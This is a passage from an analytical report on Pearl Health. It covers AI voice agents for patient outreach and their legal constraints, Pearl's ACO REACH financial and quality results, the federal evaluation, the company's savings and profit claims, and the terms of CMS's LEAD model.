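Companies already use AI for much of this work. Hippocratic AI's *Announcing the Next Gen of Healthcare AI* lists agents that schedule wellness visits and check on patients who have been hospitalized with pneumonia. Fierce Healthcare's *Assort Health rolls out outbound AI agent for personalized patient outreach* reports that more than 1,000 providers use Assort's agent. Pearl's idea is therefore feasible, but the company would be entering a crowded market.

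In a study by Emory Healthcare in Georgia, an AI voice agent called 2,000 people with high blood pressure, most of them over 65, to collect readings. It reached 85% of them, and 67% of those completed the call, or about 57% of everyone on the list. Each reading cost 89% less than when nurses made the calls. The researchers presented the results at an American Heart Association meeting in September 2025.

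The study is good evidence that many older people will talk to an AI agent, but it had no control group. Asking for a blood pressure reading is also simpler than judging whether somebody is recovering safely. More than 40% of the patients did not complete a call, so a practice would need another way to contact such patients.

Most other figures come from companies that sell or promote the technology:

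- **Reach.** According to Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Healthcare's Age of Abundance* (2026), AI completed outreach at Advocate Health in one month that had previously taken 12 months of cold calling. This shows speed, but not how many patients then received useful care.
- **Bookings.** Assort Health (2026) reports that 64% of referrals led to a scheduled appointment and that patients booked 61% of flu shot appointments through AI. The second figure is a share of bookings, so it doesn't reveal how many of the people contacted agreed to come. Neither figure is specific to older patients.
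- **Staff time.** The American Hospital Association's *Amazon Introduces Agentic AI for Health Care Providers* (2026) describes a health system that saved a minute per call and moved 630 hours of work a week from checking patients' identities to helping them. That is equal to about 16 full-time jobs, at an organisation with 3.2 million patient interactions a year.

Numbers on medical errors are harder to find. Bhimani and colleagues (2025) tested Hippocratic AI's system in about 307,000 simulated calls, with nurses and doctors playing the patients, and reported that the newest version gave correct medical advice 99.38% of the time. At that rate, about 116 of 18,665 post-discharge calls would include wrong advice. Many of those mistakes might be harmless, and human callers make mistakes too. But errors could be more common with real patients, since a tired 85-year-old with poor hearing may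 speak less clearly than a clinician playing a patient.

Voice models have improved since then, and the remaining problems have as much to do with phone numbers, calendars and available nurses as with the AI's command of language. Answering patients' calls is also easier than phoning them unexpectedly. *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* (Vartabedian, 2026) reports that the insurance agency eHealth used voice agents to deal with heavy call volumes during Medicare enrolment, but these people had chosen to call.

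Rock Health's *Will agentic AI expand access—or widen gaps?* notes that the phone is still an important way to reach many people in Medicare Advantage and people with lower literacy. Agents could help them because they can be available at any hour and in several languages. But if the agents work badly for people with hearing loss or strong accents, the patients who already get the least care could fall further behind. Pearl should report results for these groups separately, because a good average could hide the problem.

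### Privacy, consent and disclosure

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, generally allows a practice to use patient information for treatment and care coordination without separate permission. Pearl and any voice software supplier that handles the data must sign contracts to protect it. The agent also must not reveal health information to just anyone who answers the phone.

One example is *Mia*, an AI agent used by the Louisiana health system Ochsner Health. It calls from a number that patients can save, identifies itself as AI and asks for the patient's date of birth. It never asks for passwords or payment information, which helps patients distinguish it from a scam. However, a date of birth is a fairly weak identity check because a relative would usually know it.

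A separate law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, restricts calls with artificial or prerecorded voices. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial, so a practice generally needs a patient's consent before an agent calls. The FCC treats patients who give their number to a healthcare provider as having agreed to calls about their care, unless they say otherwise. The case for consent is weaker if Pearl finds the number in a hospital's records.

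The FCC also exempts some healthcare calls to mobile phones from the consent rule, including appointment reminders and follow-up after discharge. But the call must be free to the patient and last no more than a minute, and a useful conversation with an agent would usually take longer. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, federal trial courts no longer have to accept the FCC's reading of the law, so its rulings are a less certain defence.

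Wrong numbers are therefore a legal risk as well as a practical one. If a patient's old number now belongs to someone else, that person has not agreed to the calls and can claim $500 for each one, or up to $1,500 if the violation is wilful.

Pearl works in more than 40 states, and their rules on disclosing AI differ. Since January 2025, California has required healthcare providers to tell patients when generative AI produces a message about their health, and to explain how to reach a person. On a phone call, the notice must come at the beginning and the end. The law does not cover purely administrative messages, such as appointment scheduling, or messages that a licensed professional has reviewed. A call to book a wellness visit could be exempt, but one that asked about chest pain probably would not be. Texas has required providers to disclose the use of AI in treatment since January 2026.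 Pearl's safest policy would be to have its agents identify themselves as AI on every call.

The law is less clear about who pays if an agent misses an emergency. In articles from 2025 and 2026, Pearl argued that current law favours treating AI agents as tools and holding the companies that develop and deploy them responsible, and that ordinary insurance leaves gaps. Pearl and its practices would have reason to settle who is liable before letting an agent handle post-discharge calls.

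### Technology "rather than clinical workforce expansion"

Agarwala's claim that Pearl succeeds through technology is plausible in a narrow sense, because Pearl does not need to open clinics or hire a doctor for every new group of patients. Pearl also promises customers in its marketing that they will need no new staff and that it will "work with your existing teams" (Pearl Health).

But those teams are a large part of how the system works. Practice employees make the calls, doctors see the patients, and Pearl has some clinical staff of its own. Its 2025 review describes an 80-year-old woman whom a Pearl care manager called within 24 hours of her discharge to go through her medicines. Agarwala also made her claim while the agents that might replace such calls were still in development, so any results Pearl had achieved by then came from software and people together.

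In November 2026, Pearl argued that value-based care should rely on automation instead of more staff, and cited an administrative ratio below 1.3%. If this is a share of its $3.6 billion in medical spend, it comes to as much as $47 million a year. That would be low for a risk-bearing business, but it probably leaves out the wages of staff at the practices, whose work may make Pearl look more efficient.

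More automation could increase the need for clinicians. If an agent books 1,000 extra 30-minute wellness visits, staff have to provide another 500 hours of appointments. Wong, Khan and colleagues argue in *Operational Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Targeted Intervention System Design in Healthcare* (2026) that sending every patient the same reminders wastes limited care management resources. AI makes reminders cheap to send, but practices still have to decide which patients get the appointments.

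To support the investor's claim, Pearl would need to publish clinical and administrative hours per 1,000 patients, at Pearl and at its practices, before and after the practices adopt the software. It could then randomly assign similar patients to calls from staff or from an agent with a nurse on hand, and compare completed visits, hospital admissions, missed warning signs and total staff time. If the agent group did as well with fewer staff hours, Pearl would have good evidence that technology can substitute for extra staff.

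## What Pearl's results and the federal evaluation show

Pearl's two REACH ACOs lost a total of $19.8 million in 2023, their first year in the programme. Pearl Primary Care Network lost $14.3 million and The Pearl Network lost $5.5 million, according to Pearl Health's *About Pearl Primary Care Network* and *About The Pearl Network*. In 2024, Pearl Primary Care Network earned $2.99 million.

CMS paid or collected these sums, so they are the best public evidence of how the costs of Pearl's patients compared with Medicare's targets. Pearl shares gains and losses with its practices, so the sums don't equal its own profit or loss.

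### Pearl's settlements

| ACO | Contract | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Primary Care Network | REACH Professional | −$14,298,759 | +$2,987,781 | not posted by November 2026 |
| Pearl Network | REACH Global | −$5,522,239 | not posted by March 2026 | not posted by March 2026 |
| Pearl Care 1 and Pearl Care 4 | MSSP | not yet in MSSP | not yet in MSSP | no result by spring 2026 |

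Each REACH ACO had the same risk option in 2023 and 2024, according to CMS's *Performance Year 2023 Participant Overview* and *ACO REACH Model List of PY2024 Participants* (2024).

The main figure missing from the table is Pearl Network's 2024 result. CMS released figures for each of the 115 REACH ACOs on 9 July 2026, the day after Pearl announced its financing. If Pearl Network lost more than $3 million in 2024, that loss wiped out the other ACO's $2.99 million gain, so it is unclear from that gain alone whether Pearl's REACH business had a net gain. Pearl would have known both results well before July, because CMS settles with ACOs long before it publishes the figures, and investors could have asked to see them.

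Pearl's MSSP record is even shorter. Pearl Health's *About Pearl Care* lists 33 participating practices and clinics in Pearl Care 1, and another company page lists 25 in Pearl Care 4. Both ACOs started in 2025, and as of spring 2026 neither had financial or quality results.

The 2023 loss was large for a company of Pearl's size at the time. Pearl had about 43,000 Medicare patients in January 2023. If they were all in these two ACOs, the loss was about $460 per patient, or nearly 4% of what a typical Pearl patient costs Medicare in a year. It also equaled more than a third of the $55 million in equity Pearl raised that month.

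Pearl has not disclosed how much of the loss it paid itself. Lowell's team at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted the independent federal evaluation of REACH. *Evaluation of the ACO REACH Model* (Lowell, 2026) reports that 92% of ACOs shared savings with their practitioners in 2023, but only 26% shared losses. Pearl's individual risk pools suggest that some of its larger groups did bear losses.

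### How an ACO can save money and still owe CMS

A Global ACO can have gross savings and still owe CMS, because the discount and any unearned quality withhold lower its benchmark. This may have happened to Pearl Network in 2023, when the discount was 3%. For example, if its original benchmark had been $200 million and its patients had cost $199.5 million, it would have saved $500,000 before the discount. The discount would have lowered the benchmark by $6 million, to $194 million, and Pearl Network would have owed $5.5 million, almost exactly what it did owe. If its original benchmark was instead below about $184 million, which corresponds to roughly 15,000 patients, the same debt would mean that its patients cost more than that benchmark.

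Pearl Primary Care Network's result is easier to interpret, because the Professional option has no discount and the ACO bears at most half of any loss. The ACO owed $14.3 million, so its costs were at least $28.6 million over the final benchmark. The quality withhold cannot explain an overrun of that size. CMS used a 2% withhold in 2024, so a quality score of 67.1% would lower the target by about 0.7%. For that to produce a $28.6 million overrun, the ACO's benchmark would have to exceed $4 billion, which is more than Pearl's entire medical spend today. The ACO's patients therefore almost certainly cost more than Medicare's original target.

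By the same reasoning, the 2024 gain of $2.99 million means that costs were roughly $6 million below the final benchmark.

### What might explain the improvement

Better care may be part of the reason the ACO went from at least $28.6 million over target to $6 million under it in one year, but the ACO itself also changed a great deal. It listed practices in 26 states in 2023, and in about 40 states and the District of Columbia in 2024. Alabama and New Hampshire disappeared from its list and appeared on Pearl Network's, so Pearl may have moved some practices from one ACO to the other.

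The benchmark reflects each practice's own spending history. Pearl could therefore have improved its result by adding practices whose spending was already low relative to their benchmarks, or by dropping expensive ones. More complete diagnosis coding would also have raised the benchmark. After such a bad year, some improvement was likely by chance alone.

Lowell gives four likely reasons for the better results across REACH in 2023: CMS had changed the benchmark, continuing ACOs had become better at saving, weak performers had left, and the newcomers were a selective group. Of these, only the improvement among continuing ACOs has much to do with how well an ACO looks after its patients.

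The effect of Pearl's software is even harder to identify. Two-thirds of REACH ACOs told the evaluators that by 2023 they could use predictive models to find high-risk patients. CMS (2026) reports that 65% received real-time notice of hospital admissions and 56% received real-time notice of emergency visits. Pearl's competitors therefore had many similar tools, and a good or bad settlement could come from the contract, the practices, the staff or the software.

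### Quality scores

Pearl Primary Care Network's total quality score rose from 67.1% to 92.9%, above the 2024 average of 80.4% for standard and new-entrant ACOs. The individual measures changed much less, and two of the four got worse.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | Change | 2024 average for similar REACH ACOs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmissions within 30 days (lower is better) | 15.87% | 15.41% | better | 15.47% |
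| Unplanned admissions per 100 patients with several chronic conditions (lower is better) | 33.76 | 34.09 | worse | 31.38 |
| Timely follow-up (higher is better) | 73.15% | 77.33% | better | 77.50% |
| Patient survey (higher is better) | 93.44% | 91.56% | worse | no comparable figure |

The averages come from HealthPartners' *ACO REACH*, a results page for an ACO of the same type in Minnesota. Pearl was close to average on readmissions and follow-up, but its rate of unplanned admissions was nearly 9% above average, even though CMS adjusts this measure for how sick the patients are. In 2023, Pearl had described a model for predicting these admissions, so its software should have had its clearest effect on this measure. The new practices may have brought in patients with higher admission rates, which would hide an improvement at the older ones.

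Pearl's follow-up rate rose by 4.2 percentage points, while the REACH average rose by 5.7 points, according to CMS. Pearl started the period above average and finished slightly below it.

Readmissions fell by about 3%, or roughly five fewer for every 1,000 patients who left hospital. That is far less than the 17% fall Pearl claims between 2023 and 2025 among clients who used its platform consistently. The two figures cover different years and groups, so both could be correct. But the 3% figure covers all the ACO's practices, including those Pearl found hard to engage.

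How could the total score rise by 26 points when the measures moved so little? Texas Health's *2024 ACO Quality Results*, a CMS score sheet for another REACH ACO, shows how the calculation works:

*Total score = (points earned ÷ points possible) × improvement multiplier + reporting bonus*

Each of the four measures is worth up to 10 points. CMS awards points on the three claims-based measures by comparing the ACO with medical groups outside REACH. Many groups have similar readmission rates, so a small improvement can move an ACO past a lot of them. An ACO can do worse than the REACH average and still score well. Texas Health had 32.34 unplanned admissions per 100 patients, also above the REACH average, and earned 9.25 points.

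The multiplier was 1.0 for ACOs that passed CMS's improvement test in 2024 and 0.5 for those that failed. Pearl Primary Care Network must have passed, since an ACO that failed could not have scored above 60%. The reporting bonus added 5 to 10 points for collecting data on patients' backgrounds and social needs. Without the bonus, Pearl's score would have been between 82.9% and 87.9%.

So 92.9% is a good score under CMS's rules, but it does not mean that care improved by a quarter. With the 5% withhold that applies in 2026, an ACO that scores 92.9% keeps about 1.3 percentage points more of its benchmark than one that scores 67.1%. On a $144 million benchmark, that is almost $1.9 million before any sharing with CMS.

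Pearl Network's 2023 measures were mixed. Its rate of unplanned admissions (29.22) was much lower than the other ACO's, and its readmission rate was 15.33%. Timely follow-up was 71.43%, close to that year's average of 71.80%. Its patient survey score was 69.38%, compared with 93.44% at Pearl Primary Care Network, a difference Pearl does not explain.

Pearl set tougher goals for its sample practice in 2024. The Pearl Health report lists targets of fewer than 28 unplanned admissions, more than 85% timely follow-up and a readmission rate below 14%. Pearl Primary Care Network missed all three that year.

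### How other REACH ACOs did

Most REACH ACOs made money while Pearl was losing it. In 2023, 73% of all ACOs and 67% of those on the Professional option earned savings, according to CMS's *ACO REACH Model* (2024). ACOs that had just joined, like Pearl's, earned an average of 1.7% of their benchmarks after CMS took its share.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross savings | $1.64 billion (5.8%) | $2.51 billion (6.7%) |
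| Net savings to ACOs | $948 million (3.4%) | $1.52 billion (4.2%) |
| Net savings to CMS, compared with benchmarks | $695 million (2.6%) | $988 million (2.6%) |
| ACOs that earned savings | 73% | 83% |
| Net savings rate of ACOs that began in 2023 | 1.7% | 2.4% |

Like most ACOs, Pearl Primary Care Network had a gain in 2024, but its gain was probably below average. Its $2.99 million would equal the average of 2.4% of benchmark only if the ACO had about 10,000 patients, and with practices in about 40 states, it probably had more. The comparison is a little unfair to Pearl because most ACOs chose Global, which lets them keep a larger share of big savings.

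The 83% success rate also makes the programme look better than it is. ACOs could leave before 31 March 2024 without owing anything for that year, and seven did. An ACO that expected a loss had good reason to leave. CMS's *ACO REACH Model Financial and Quality Results for Performance Year 2024* (2026) attributes 53% of all ACO savings to the ACOs that started in 2021. That group has had more time both to improve and to lose many of its weaker members.

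Some large ACOs still lost money. Healthcare Dive (2026) reports that Vytalize Health, which like Pearl supports doctors and takes on risk with them, lost $99.7 million in 2024 on more than 160,000 patients. CVS lost $69.5 million on more than 210,000. These losses were only 4.2% and 2.1% of the companies' respective benchmarks.

Pearl now has more patients than either, so the same percentage loss could be several times the $19.8 million its REACH ACOs lost in 2023.

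### The independent evaluation

All the results so far compare costs with a benchmark. The federal evaluation instead estimates what the patients' care would have cost if REACH had never existed.

Nobody can observe that directly, so Lowell and her team used a comparison group of similar Traditional Medicare patients in the same areas whose doctors were not in REACH. Some of those doctors were in MSSP or another payment test, and others were in ordinary fee-for-service. The evaluators compared how much each group's costs had changed since before the programme, a method called difference-in-differences.

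For example, suppose patients in both groups cost $12,000 a year each at the start, and REACH patients later cost $12,480 while the others cost $12,600. Costs rose in both groups, but by $120 less in REACH, so the evaluators would credit the programme with saving that amount, or about 1%.

Now suppose CMS had set the REACH benchmark at $13,250. The same ACO would report gross savings of $770 per patient, or 5.8%. After a 3% discount, CMS would pay it about $372 per patient, which would bring Medicare's total cost to $12,852. If Medicare also paid ACOs in the comparison group $150 per patient in bonuses, its total cost for that group would be $12,750. Medicare would therefore spend $102 more per REACH patient, even though the ACO beat its benchmark and reduced the cost of care.

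The actual results for 2023 were very close to this. REACH ACOs reported gross savings of 5.8%, but the evaluation found that they had reduced gross spending by 1.0%, or $126 per patient. Net spending rose by 0.8%, or $102 per patient, because CMS paid the ACOs more in rewards than it saved on care.

| | 2023 | 2024 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|
| Gross savings compared with benchmarks | 5.8% | 6.7% |
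| Evaluated change in gross spending | −1.0% | −2.2% |
| Evaluated change in net spending | +0.8% | +0.2% |

The 2024 preview, which CMS published in July 2026, was more favourable. Gross spending fell by $309 per patient, or $706.1 million in total, but this was only 28% of the $2.51 billion that ACOs saved against their benchmarks. Net spending rose by $55.3 million in 2024 and by $492.5 million over the programme's first four years.

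Almost all ACOs, including Pearl's, are standard, and their results were better than the overall figure. Together with the few new entrants, standard ACOs reduced gross spending by 2.0%. Net spending on their patients fell by 0.1%, or $29.7 million, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The overall increase came from ACOs for very sick patients, which treat less than 3% of the people in REACH. They cut gross spending by 8.9%, but CMS paid them so much that net spending on their patients rose by 9.1%.

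For a typical ACO like Pearl's, the best estimate is that the programme reduced spending on care somewhat in 2024 but left Medicare's total costs about the same. Nearly all of the savings went to the ACOs.

Lower use of hospitals and skilled nursing facilities plausibly explains the reductions. Standard and new-entrant ACOs had 2.5% fewer hospital admissions, 1.6% fewer emergency visits and observation stays, and 3.8% fewer days in skilled nursing facilities. They also did better on several quality measures, including some that did not affect their pay. The quality results are good evidence that ACOs did not save money simply by denying people care.

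Results also differed by type of organisation. In 2023, standard ACOs made up of individual practices reduced gross spending by 1.3%. Those built around hospital systems increased it by 0.8% over the first three years. This is encouraging for the business Pearl started with, but it suggests that savings may be harder to achieve with the hospital groups it now pursues. Hospitals lose income when admissions fall, so they have less incentive to prevent them. But ACOs chose their own structures, and other differences between them could explain the gap.

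The evaluation also has weaknesses. It treats results as significant at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%, and its estimates have changed. In 2024, CMS cited an evaluated loss of $632.2 million for 2022 alone, but the losses in the newest report total only about $437 million for 2021 to 2023. Small differences in the comparison group can evidently change the result by hundreds of millions of dollars.

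### How CMS and the ACOs interpret the results

CMS presents the evaluation as a success. Its July 2026 commentary carries the headline claim that ACO REACH delivered better care "at lower cost" in 2024. That is correct for gross spending, but the same document reports that net spending rose. CMS's *ACO REACH Improves Healthcare Quality* (2026) calls the results "strong evidence" that ACOs make health care better and more affordable. It reports the net saving for standard and new-entrant ACOs and notes that this was not statistically significant, but omits the overall increase in net spending.

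CMS's better argument is that many patients in the comparison group were in other ACOs, whose doctors were also trying to save money, which made savings from REACH harder to detect. When the evaluators compared REACH in 2023 only with patients outside ACOs, its effect on spending looked more favourable. CMS concedes that this second comparison was less rigorous, because the people who remain outside ACOs tend to be different.

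Mara McDermott, chief executive of Accountable for Health, an advocacy group for accountable care, told Healthcare Innovation that more than half of Traditional Medicare patients now see doctors in accountable care arrangements (*In Performance Year 2024, REACH ACOs Generated $2.5 Billion in Savings*). She argues that this makes a suitable comparison group hard to find and causes evaluations to understate the benefits.

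She is right if the question is whether accountable care saves money compared with plain fee-for-service. But Medicare also has to decide whether to run a separate programme with more financial risk and bigger rewards. MSSP is a sensible comparison for that decision because many REACH practices, including many of Pearl's, would otherwise be in it.

*ACO REACH Participants Improve Care Delivery, Generate Billions of Dollars in Savings* (2026), from the ACOs' trade association NAACOS, uses the benchmark results to report $2.5 billion of gross savings, with $988.3 million "returned directly to CMS". The $988.3 million is the part of the gap between benchmarks and costs that CMS kept, rather than a payment from ACOs. It is a real saving only if the benchmarks correctly predicted what patients' care would otherwise have cost, and the evaluation suggests that they were too high.

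They may be too high partly because REACH is voluntary, and practices that already cost less than their targets have the most to gain from joining. CMS has since tightened the benchmark and raised its discount, and it expects to pay out less for 2025 and 2026. That should improve Medicare's net result, partly by reducing the income of companies like Pearl.

### The projected $500 million in savings

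In its funding announcement, Pearl Health projected "$500 million in gross healthcare system savings" while tripling its number of patients "from 2024 through the end of 2026". It did not explain how it calculated the savings, and it is unclear whether the dates apply to them or only to the growth in patients.

Fierce Healthcare gives Pearl's yearly medical spending as $1.6 billion, $2.4 billion and $3.6 billion, for a total of $7.6 billion. If the projected savings cover the same three years, they equal 6.6% of that total. CMS measures savings against the benchmark, which is spending plus savings, and on that basis the rate is 6.2%. Pearl could meet the projection with a slightly lower savings rate than the average REACH ACO had in 2024, so the projection is not outlandish.

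The calculation is rough because the spending figures are yearly rates at one point in time and may not match calendar years. The first figure may also be too high. If Pearl ends 2026 with about 250,000 patients after tripling in size, it had about 83,000 in 2024. At $12,400 per patient, their care would have cost about $1.0 billion, close to the $1.1 billion that Kopko gave Chowdhry. With Kopko's figure for that year, the savings rate Pearl needs rises to 6.6%.

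Pearl's record so far makes the target look harder to reach. Pearl Primary Care Network's settlement implies gross savings of only about $6 million to $8 million in 2024. Even if Pearl Network saved a further $50 million that year, Pearl would need to save about $440 million across 2025 and 2026, or nearly 7% of its benchmarks. Some ACOs save a larger share, but Pearl would have to reach that rate while adding many new practices, and newer ACOs have saved less on average than older ones.

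If Pearl had the same effect as the average standard ACO in the 2024 evaluation, it would have reduced the cost of care by about $155 million over the three years, or by about $70 million at the 2023 rate of 0.9%. The other several hundred million dollars of its gross savings would count as savings only relative to Medicare's targets. Pearl could be better than average, but the evaluation does not publish results for individual ACOs.

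Pearl and its practices would not receive $500 million either. REACH ACOs kept about 61% of gross savings in 2024. With the 4% discount that applies in 2026, a Global ACO that saves 6.2% keeps only about 35% of its gross savings, even with a perfect quality score.

### Profitability in 2025

Pearl also announced that it had "reached profitability in 2025", but it gave no amount and published no accounts. The profit could be for the whole year or a single quarter, and could exclude costs such as interest, tax or shares given to employees.

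An operating profit would be an achievement for a company whose ACOs lost $19.8 million two years earlier. It is plausible because Pearl's medical spend was growing by about 50% a year, and software companies can often add customers faster than costs.

But the settlements do not show where the profit came from. Pearl Health reports that 100% of Pearl Primary Care Network's shared savings for 2024 went to participating practices and other providers. If that is literally true, Pearl earned nothing directly from the $2.99 million, and its income must have come from fees, other ACOs or separate agreements with the practices.

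Medicare's payment delay also makes Pearl's 2025 profit uncertain, because CMS had not settled that year's costs when the year ended. If Pearl included savings earned in 2025, its profit would depend on its own forecast of what CMS would pay. A forecasting error of 1% on $2.4 billion of medical spend is $24 million before any savings or losses are shared, which is large compared with LeadIQ's estimate of $50 million to $100 million for Pearl's revenue. If Pearl counted only money it had already received, its 2025 profit would partly reflect its performance in 2024.

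The profit also predates Trinity's loan. Interest on the full $60 million would be about $7.2 million a year, so if Pearl made only a few million dollars in 2025, it could make a loss once it draws the full amount.

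## New contracts from 2027: the LEAD model and Medicare Advantage

ACO REACH ends on 31 December 2026, less than six months after Pearl announced its financing. CMS will settle the accounts for the programme's last year during 2027, so REACH will still bring Pearl some income or losses. But Pearl's REACH practices need a new contract to share in savings on care in 2027. Their main choices are LEAD and MSSP. Pearl also wants to enter Medicare Advantage, where it would deal with private insurers.

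LEAD runs from 1 January 2027 to the end of 2036. *Model Scope*, a guide from the actuarial firm Wakely, calls this the longest period CMS has tested for an accountable care model. Industry groups say the model offers long-term financial predictability (Early, 2026, *How CMS' LEAD ACO model may expand value-based care*).

### Where Pearl's REACH practices will go

Pearl does not appear to have said whether its two REACH ACOs applied to LEAD, or whether CMS accepted them. In July, Kopko described the company's plans for 2027 to Fierce Healthcare. He mentioned "evolving payment models" and named Medicare Advantage, but did not name LEAD.

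The number of patients who must move is also unknown, because Pearl's total of more than 250,000 includes patients in its MSSP ACOs. Two REACH ACOs of average size would have about 46,000 patients together, but Pearl's two ACOs may be much larger because they cover so many states.

Pearl must already have made most of these decisions privately. Applications were due on 17 May, according to CMS's *Long-term Enhanced ACO Design (LEAD) Model Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Accepted ACOs had until 5 August to add practices and until 8 September to remove them. A practice cannot be in LEAD and MSSP at once, so ACOs also had to resolve any overlap by 8 September.

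An ACO owes nothing for losses if it leaves LEAD by 28 February 2027 or within 30 days of receiving its benchmark report, whichever is later. But its practices would probably have missed their chance to join MSSP for 2027. An ACO that stays past the deadline and then quits after one year loses 2% of its first-year benchmark, or $2.88 million on the $144 million benchmark used in the earlier examples.

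In the first half of 2026, Pearl told practices not to rush. In January, Pearl Health's *Why You (Probably) Shouldn't Trust Early Underwriting on LEAD* advised them to be wary of anyone who was confident about every part of a forecast before CMS had published the rules. Pearl Health's *The LEAD RFA is Here* (2026) repeated the warning in April, after CMS had published its request for applications. This advice suited Pearl, since a practice that waits does not sign with a competitor. But it was also right, because in July CMS raised from 50% to 60% the share of savings that one group of ACOs can keep, which made earlier comparisons of the options out of date.

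MSSP is the obvious alternative, and Pearl already has three ACOs there that could take in practices from REACH. MSSP saved Medicare $2.5 billion in 2025, its best result so far (LaPointe, 2026, *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth*). That total covers the whole programme, so it does not show how Pearl's ACOs did.

### A newer starting point for the benchmark

For ACOs that start in 2027, LEAD bases the benchmark on what their patients cost in 2024, 2025 and 2026, whereas REACH uses 2017 to 2019 for most patients. Pearl's existing ACOs would count as "renewing", so LEAD would weight the three years equally.

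These base years stay the same for all ten years. In MSSP, CMS resets the benchmark when an ACO starts a new agreement, so an ACO that has cut its costs then gets a lower benchmark. LEAD removes that penalty, although CMS recalculates the base-year costs whenever the list of practices changes. CMS also plans to move towards standard regional rates in the second half of the model, so Pearl cannot count on today's formula through 2036.

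The newer base years are a problem for ACOs that have already saved money, because their lower costs are now part of the starting point. CMS partly makes up for this with a "prior savings adjustment". CMS's *Performance Year 2027 Alignment and Financial Methodology Paper* (2026) sets out the calculation:

1. CMS averages the ACO's gross savings per patient per month over the three base years.
2. If the ACO has grown, CMS reduces that average in proportion. An ACO that has doubled in size gets half.
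3. CMS adds 50% of the result to the benchmark, up to a cap.

Suppose an ACO with 10,000 patients had a REACH benchmark of $1,200 per patient per month and kept costs at $1,128, a saving of 6%. Its LEAD benchmark would start from $1,128, and adding back half of the $72 saving would raise it to $1,164. The table shows what the ACO would earn if its costs then stayed the same, ignoring inflation and assuming perfect quality scores.

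| Contract | Benchmark per patient per month | ACO's yearly result |
|---|---|---|
| REACH Global, 2026 | $1,200 | +$2.88 million |
| REACH Professional, 2026 | $1,200 | +$4.10 million |
| LEAD Global, no growth since the base years | $1,164 | +$0.13 million |
| LEAD Professional, no growth since the base years | $1,164 | +$2.59 million |
| LEAD Global, patient numbers doubled | $1,146 | −$1.97 million |
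| LEAD Professional, patient numbers doubled | $1,146 | +$1.30 million |

An ACO that repeats a good REACH performance could therefore earn much less in LEAD, and the effect is worse for one that has grown quickly, as Pearl has. An ACO would have to find new savings to earn as much as before.

Pearl's growth could also reduce its adjustment in another way. CMS counts an earlier ACO's savings for 2026 only if at least 40% of the LEAD ACO's practices belonged to it that year. The threshold for 2024 and 2025 is 30%. CMS counts each tax number as one practice, regardless of how many patients it has, so a two-doctor office counts as much as a hospital group. If 45 of a LEAD ACO's 100 practices were in Pearl's REACH ACO in 2026 but only 25 were in 2024, CMS enters zero for 2024.

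One detail helps Pearl. Its $19.8 million loss came in 2023, before the base years, so it does not reduce the adjustment.

### Costs compared with the region

In LEAD's Global option, an ACO whose patients cost less than others in the same area during the base years can receive a "regional efficiency adjustment" instead of the prior savings adjustment if the regional adjustment is larger. This could considerably improve the Global results in the table. ACOs in the Professional option cannot receive the regional adjustment.

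Recruiting practices can reduce this adjustment too. CMS leaves expensive practices that are new to ACOs out of the calculation so they don't lower the ACO's measured efficiency, but it gives their patients an adjustment of zero. *Reading Between the LEAD Lines* (Mans, Bitter and Heywood, 2026) works through CMS's example of an ACO with 20% of its patients in such practices. The ACO had already reached the cap of $180.25 per patient per month, so excluding those practices could not raise its adjustment, and the zeros lowered the average across all its patients to $144.20.

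Higher-spending ACOs get more generous terms. CMS pays them an extra 1.5% of the benchmark in monthly instalments, which it does not take back or count as spending. In the Global option, their discount starts at 1.75% and rises to 3% by 2032, while lower-spending ACOs have a 3% discount from the start.

For a higher-spending Global ACO with a $144 million benchmark, an extra payment of $2.16 million offsets most of the 2027 discount of $2.52 million. In REACH, the same ACO's discount was $5.76 million in 2026. LEAD could therefore attract hospital groups with expensive patients, which are the customers Pearl now wants.

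CMS updates every benchmark each year for growth in Medicare spending. Two-thirds of the update reflects actual national and regional growth, and one-third is a forecast made in advance. If actual growth is 5% and the forecast was 8%, the blend is 6%. For 2027, CMS allows the blend to exceed actual growth by only 0.3 percentage points, so the update would be 5.3%. The limit rises to 1.5 points by 2031. CMS wants the forecast to keep benchmarks somewhat above actual spending, so that ACOs do not lower their own benchmarks by cutting spending. If the forecast is too low, the update could fall below actual growth by up to 0.2 points in 2027 and one point from 2031.

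### Choosing between Professional and Global

LEAD keeps the names of REACH's two options but changes their terms. A Professional ACO receives 60% of savings up to 10% of its benchmark and owes 50% of losses in the same range. A Global ACO keeps all of its savings or owes all of its losses up to 15% of its benchmark after the discount. The quality withhold falls from 5% to 3%, so an ACO that scores 80% on quality gives up 0.6% of its benchmark instead of 1%.

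The next table compares the terms alone, using the same $144 million benchmark in each case and full credit for quality.

| Costs compared with benchmark | REACH Global, 2026 | REACH Professional, 2026 | LEAD Global, lower-spending | LEAD Global, higher-spending, with extra payment | LEAD Professional, lower-spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% below | +$1.44 million | +$3.60 million | +$2.88 million | +$6.84 million | +$4.32 million |
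| Equal | −$5.76 million | $0 | −$4.32 million | −$0.36 million | $0 |
| 1% above | −$7.20 million | −$0.72 million | −$5.76 million | −$1.80 million | −$0.72 million |

On these terms, a lower-spending ACO earns more in Global than in Professional only if it saves more than 7.5%. For a higher-spending ACO, the threshold is about 4.4% in 2027. Mans and colleagues expect the higher savings rate to lead some ACOs to choose Professional over Global. CMS replies that the benchmark adjustments can offset the discount, which is true for an ACO that spends much less than its region.

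The choice is also harder to reverse. In REACH, Pearl Health owned one ACO of each type, which it said let practices "graduate" from Professional to Global as their savings grew. Under LEAD, a practice cannot move between two ACOs with the same organiser within a three-year period. A Professional ACO must wait four years before it can switch to Global, and a renewing Global ACO cannot switch to Professional at all. Pearl's financial modelling therefore becomes more valuable, because misjudging a practice's prospects at the start will cost the company more.

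### Other changes for a company like Pearl

LEAD requires every clinician who bills under a practice's tax number to take part, whereas REACH let ACOs sign up individual doctors. The change matters little to a small office, but a hospital group may have hundreds of specialists under one number, and all of them must agree to join.

Under LEAD, Pearl will be able to add practices and patients during the year. An ACO can add practices once after the year starts, and their patients count from 1 April. Every month, it can also add patients who have chosen one of its doctors, which REACH allows only every quarter.

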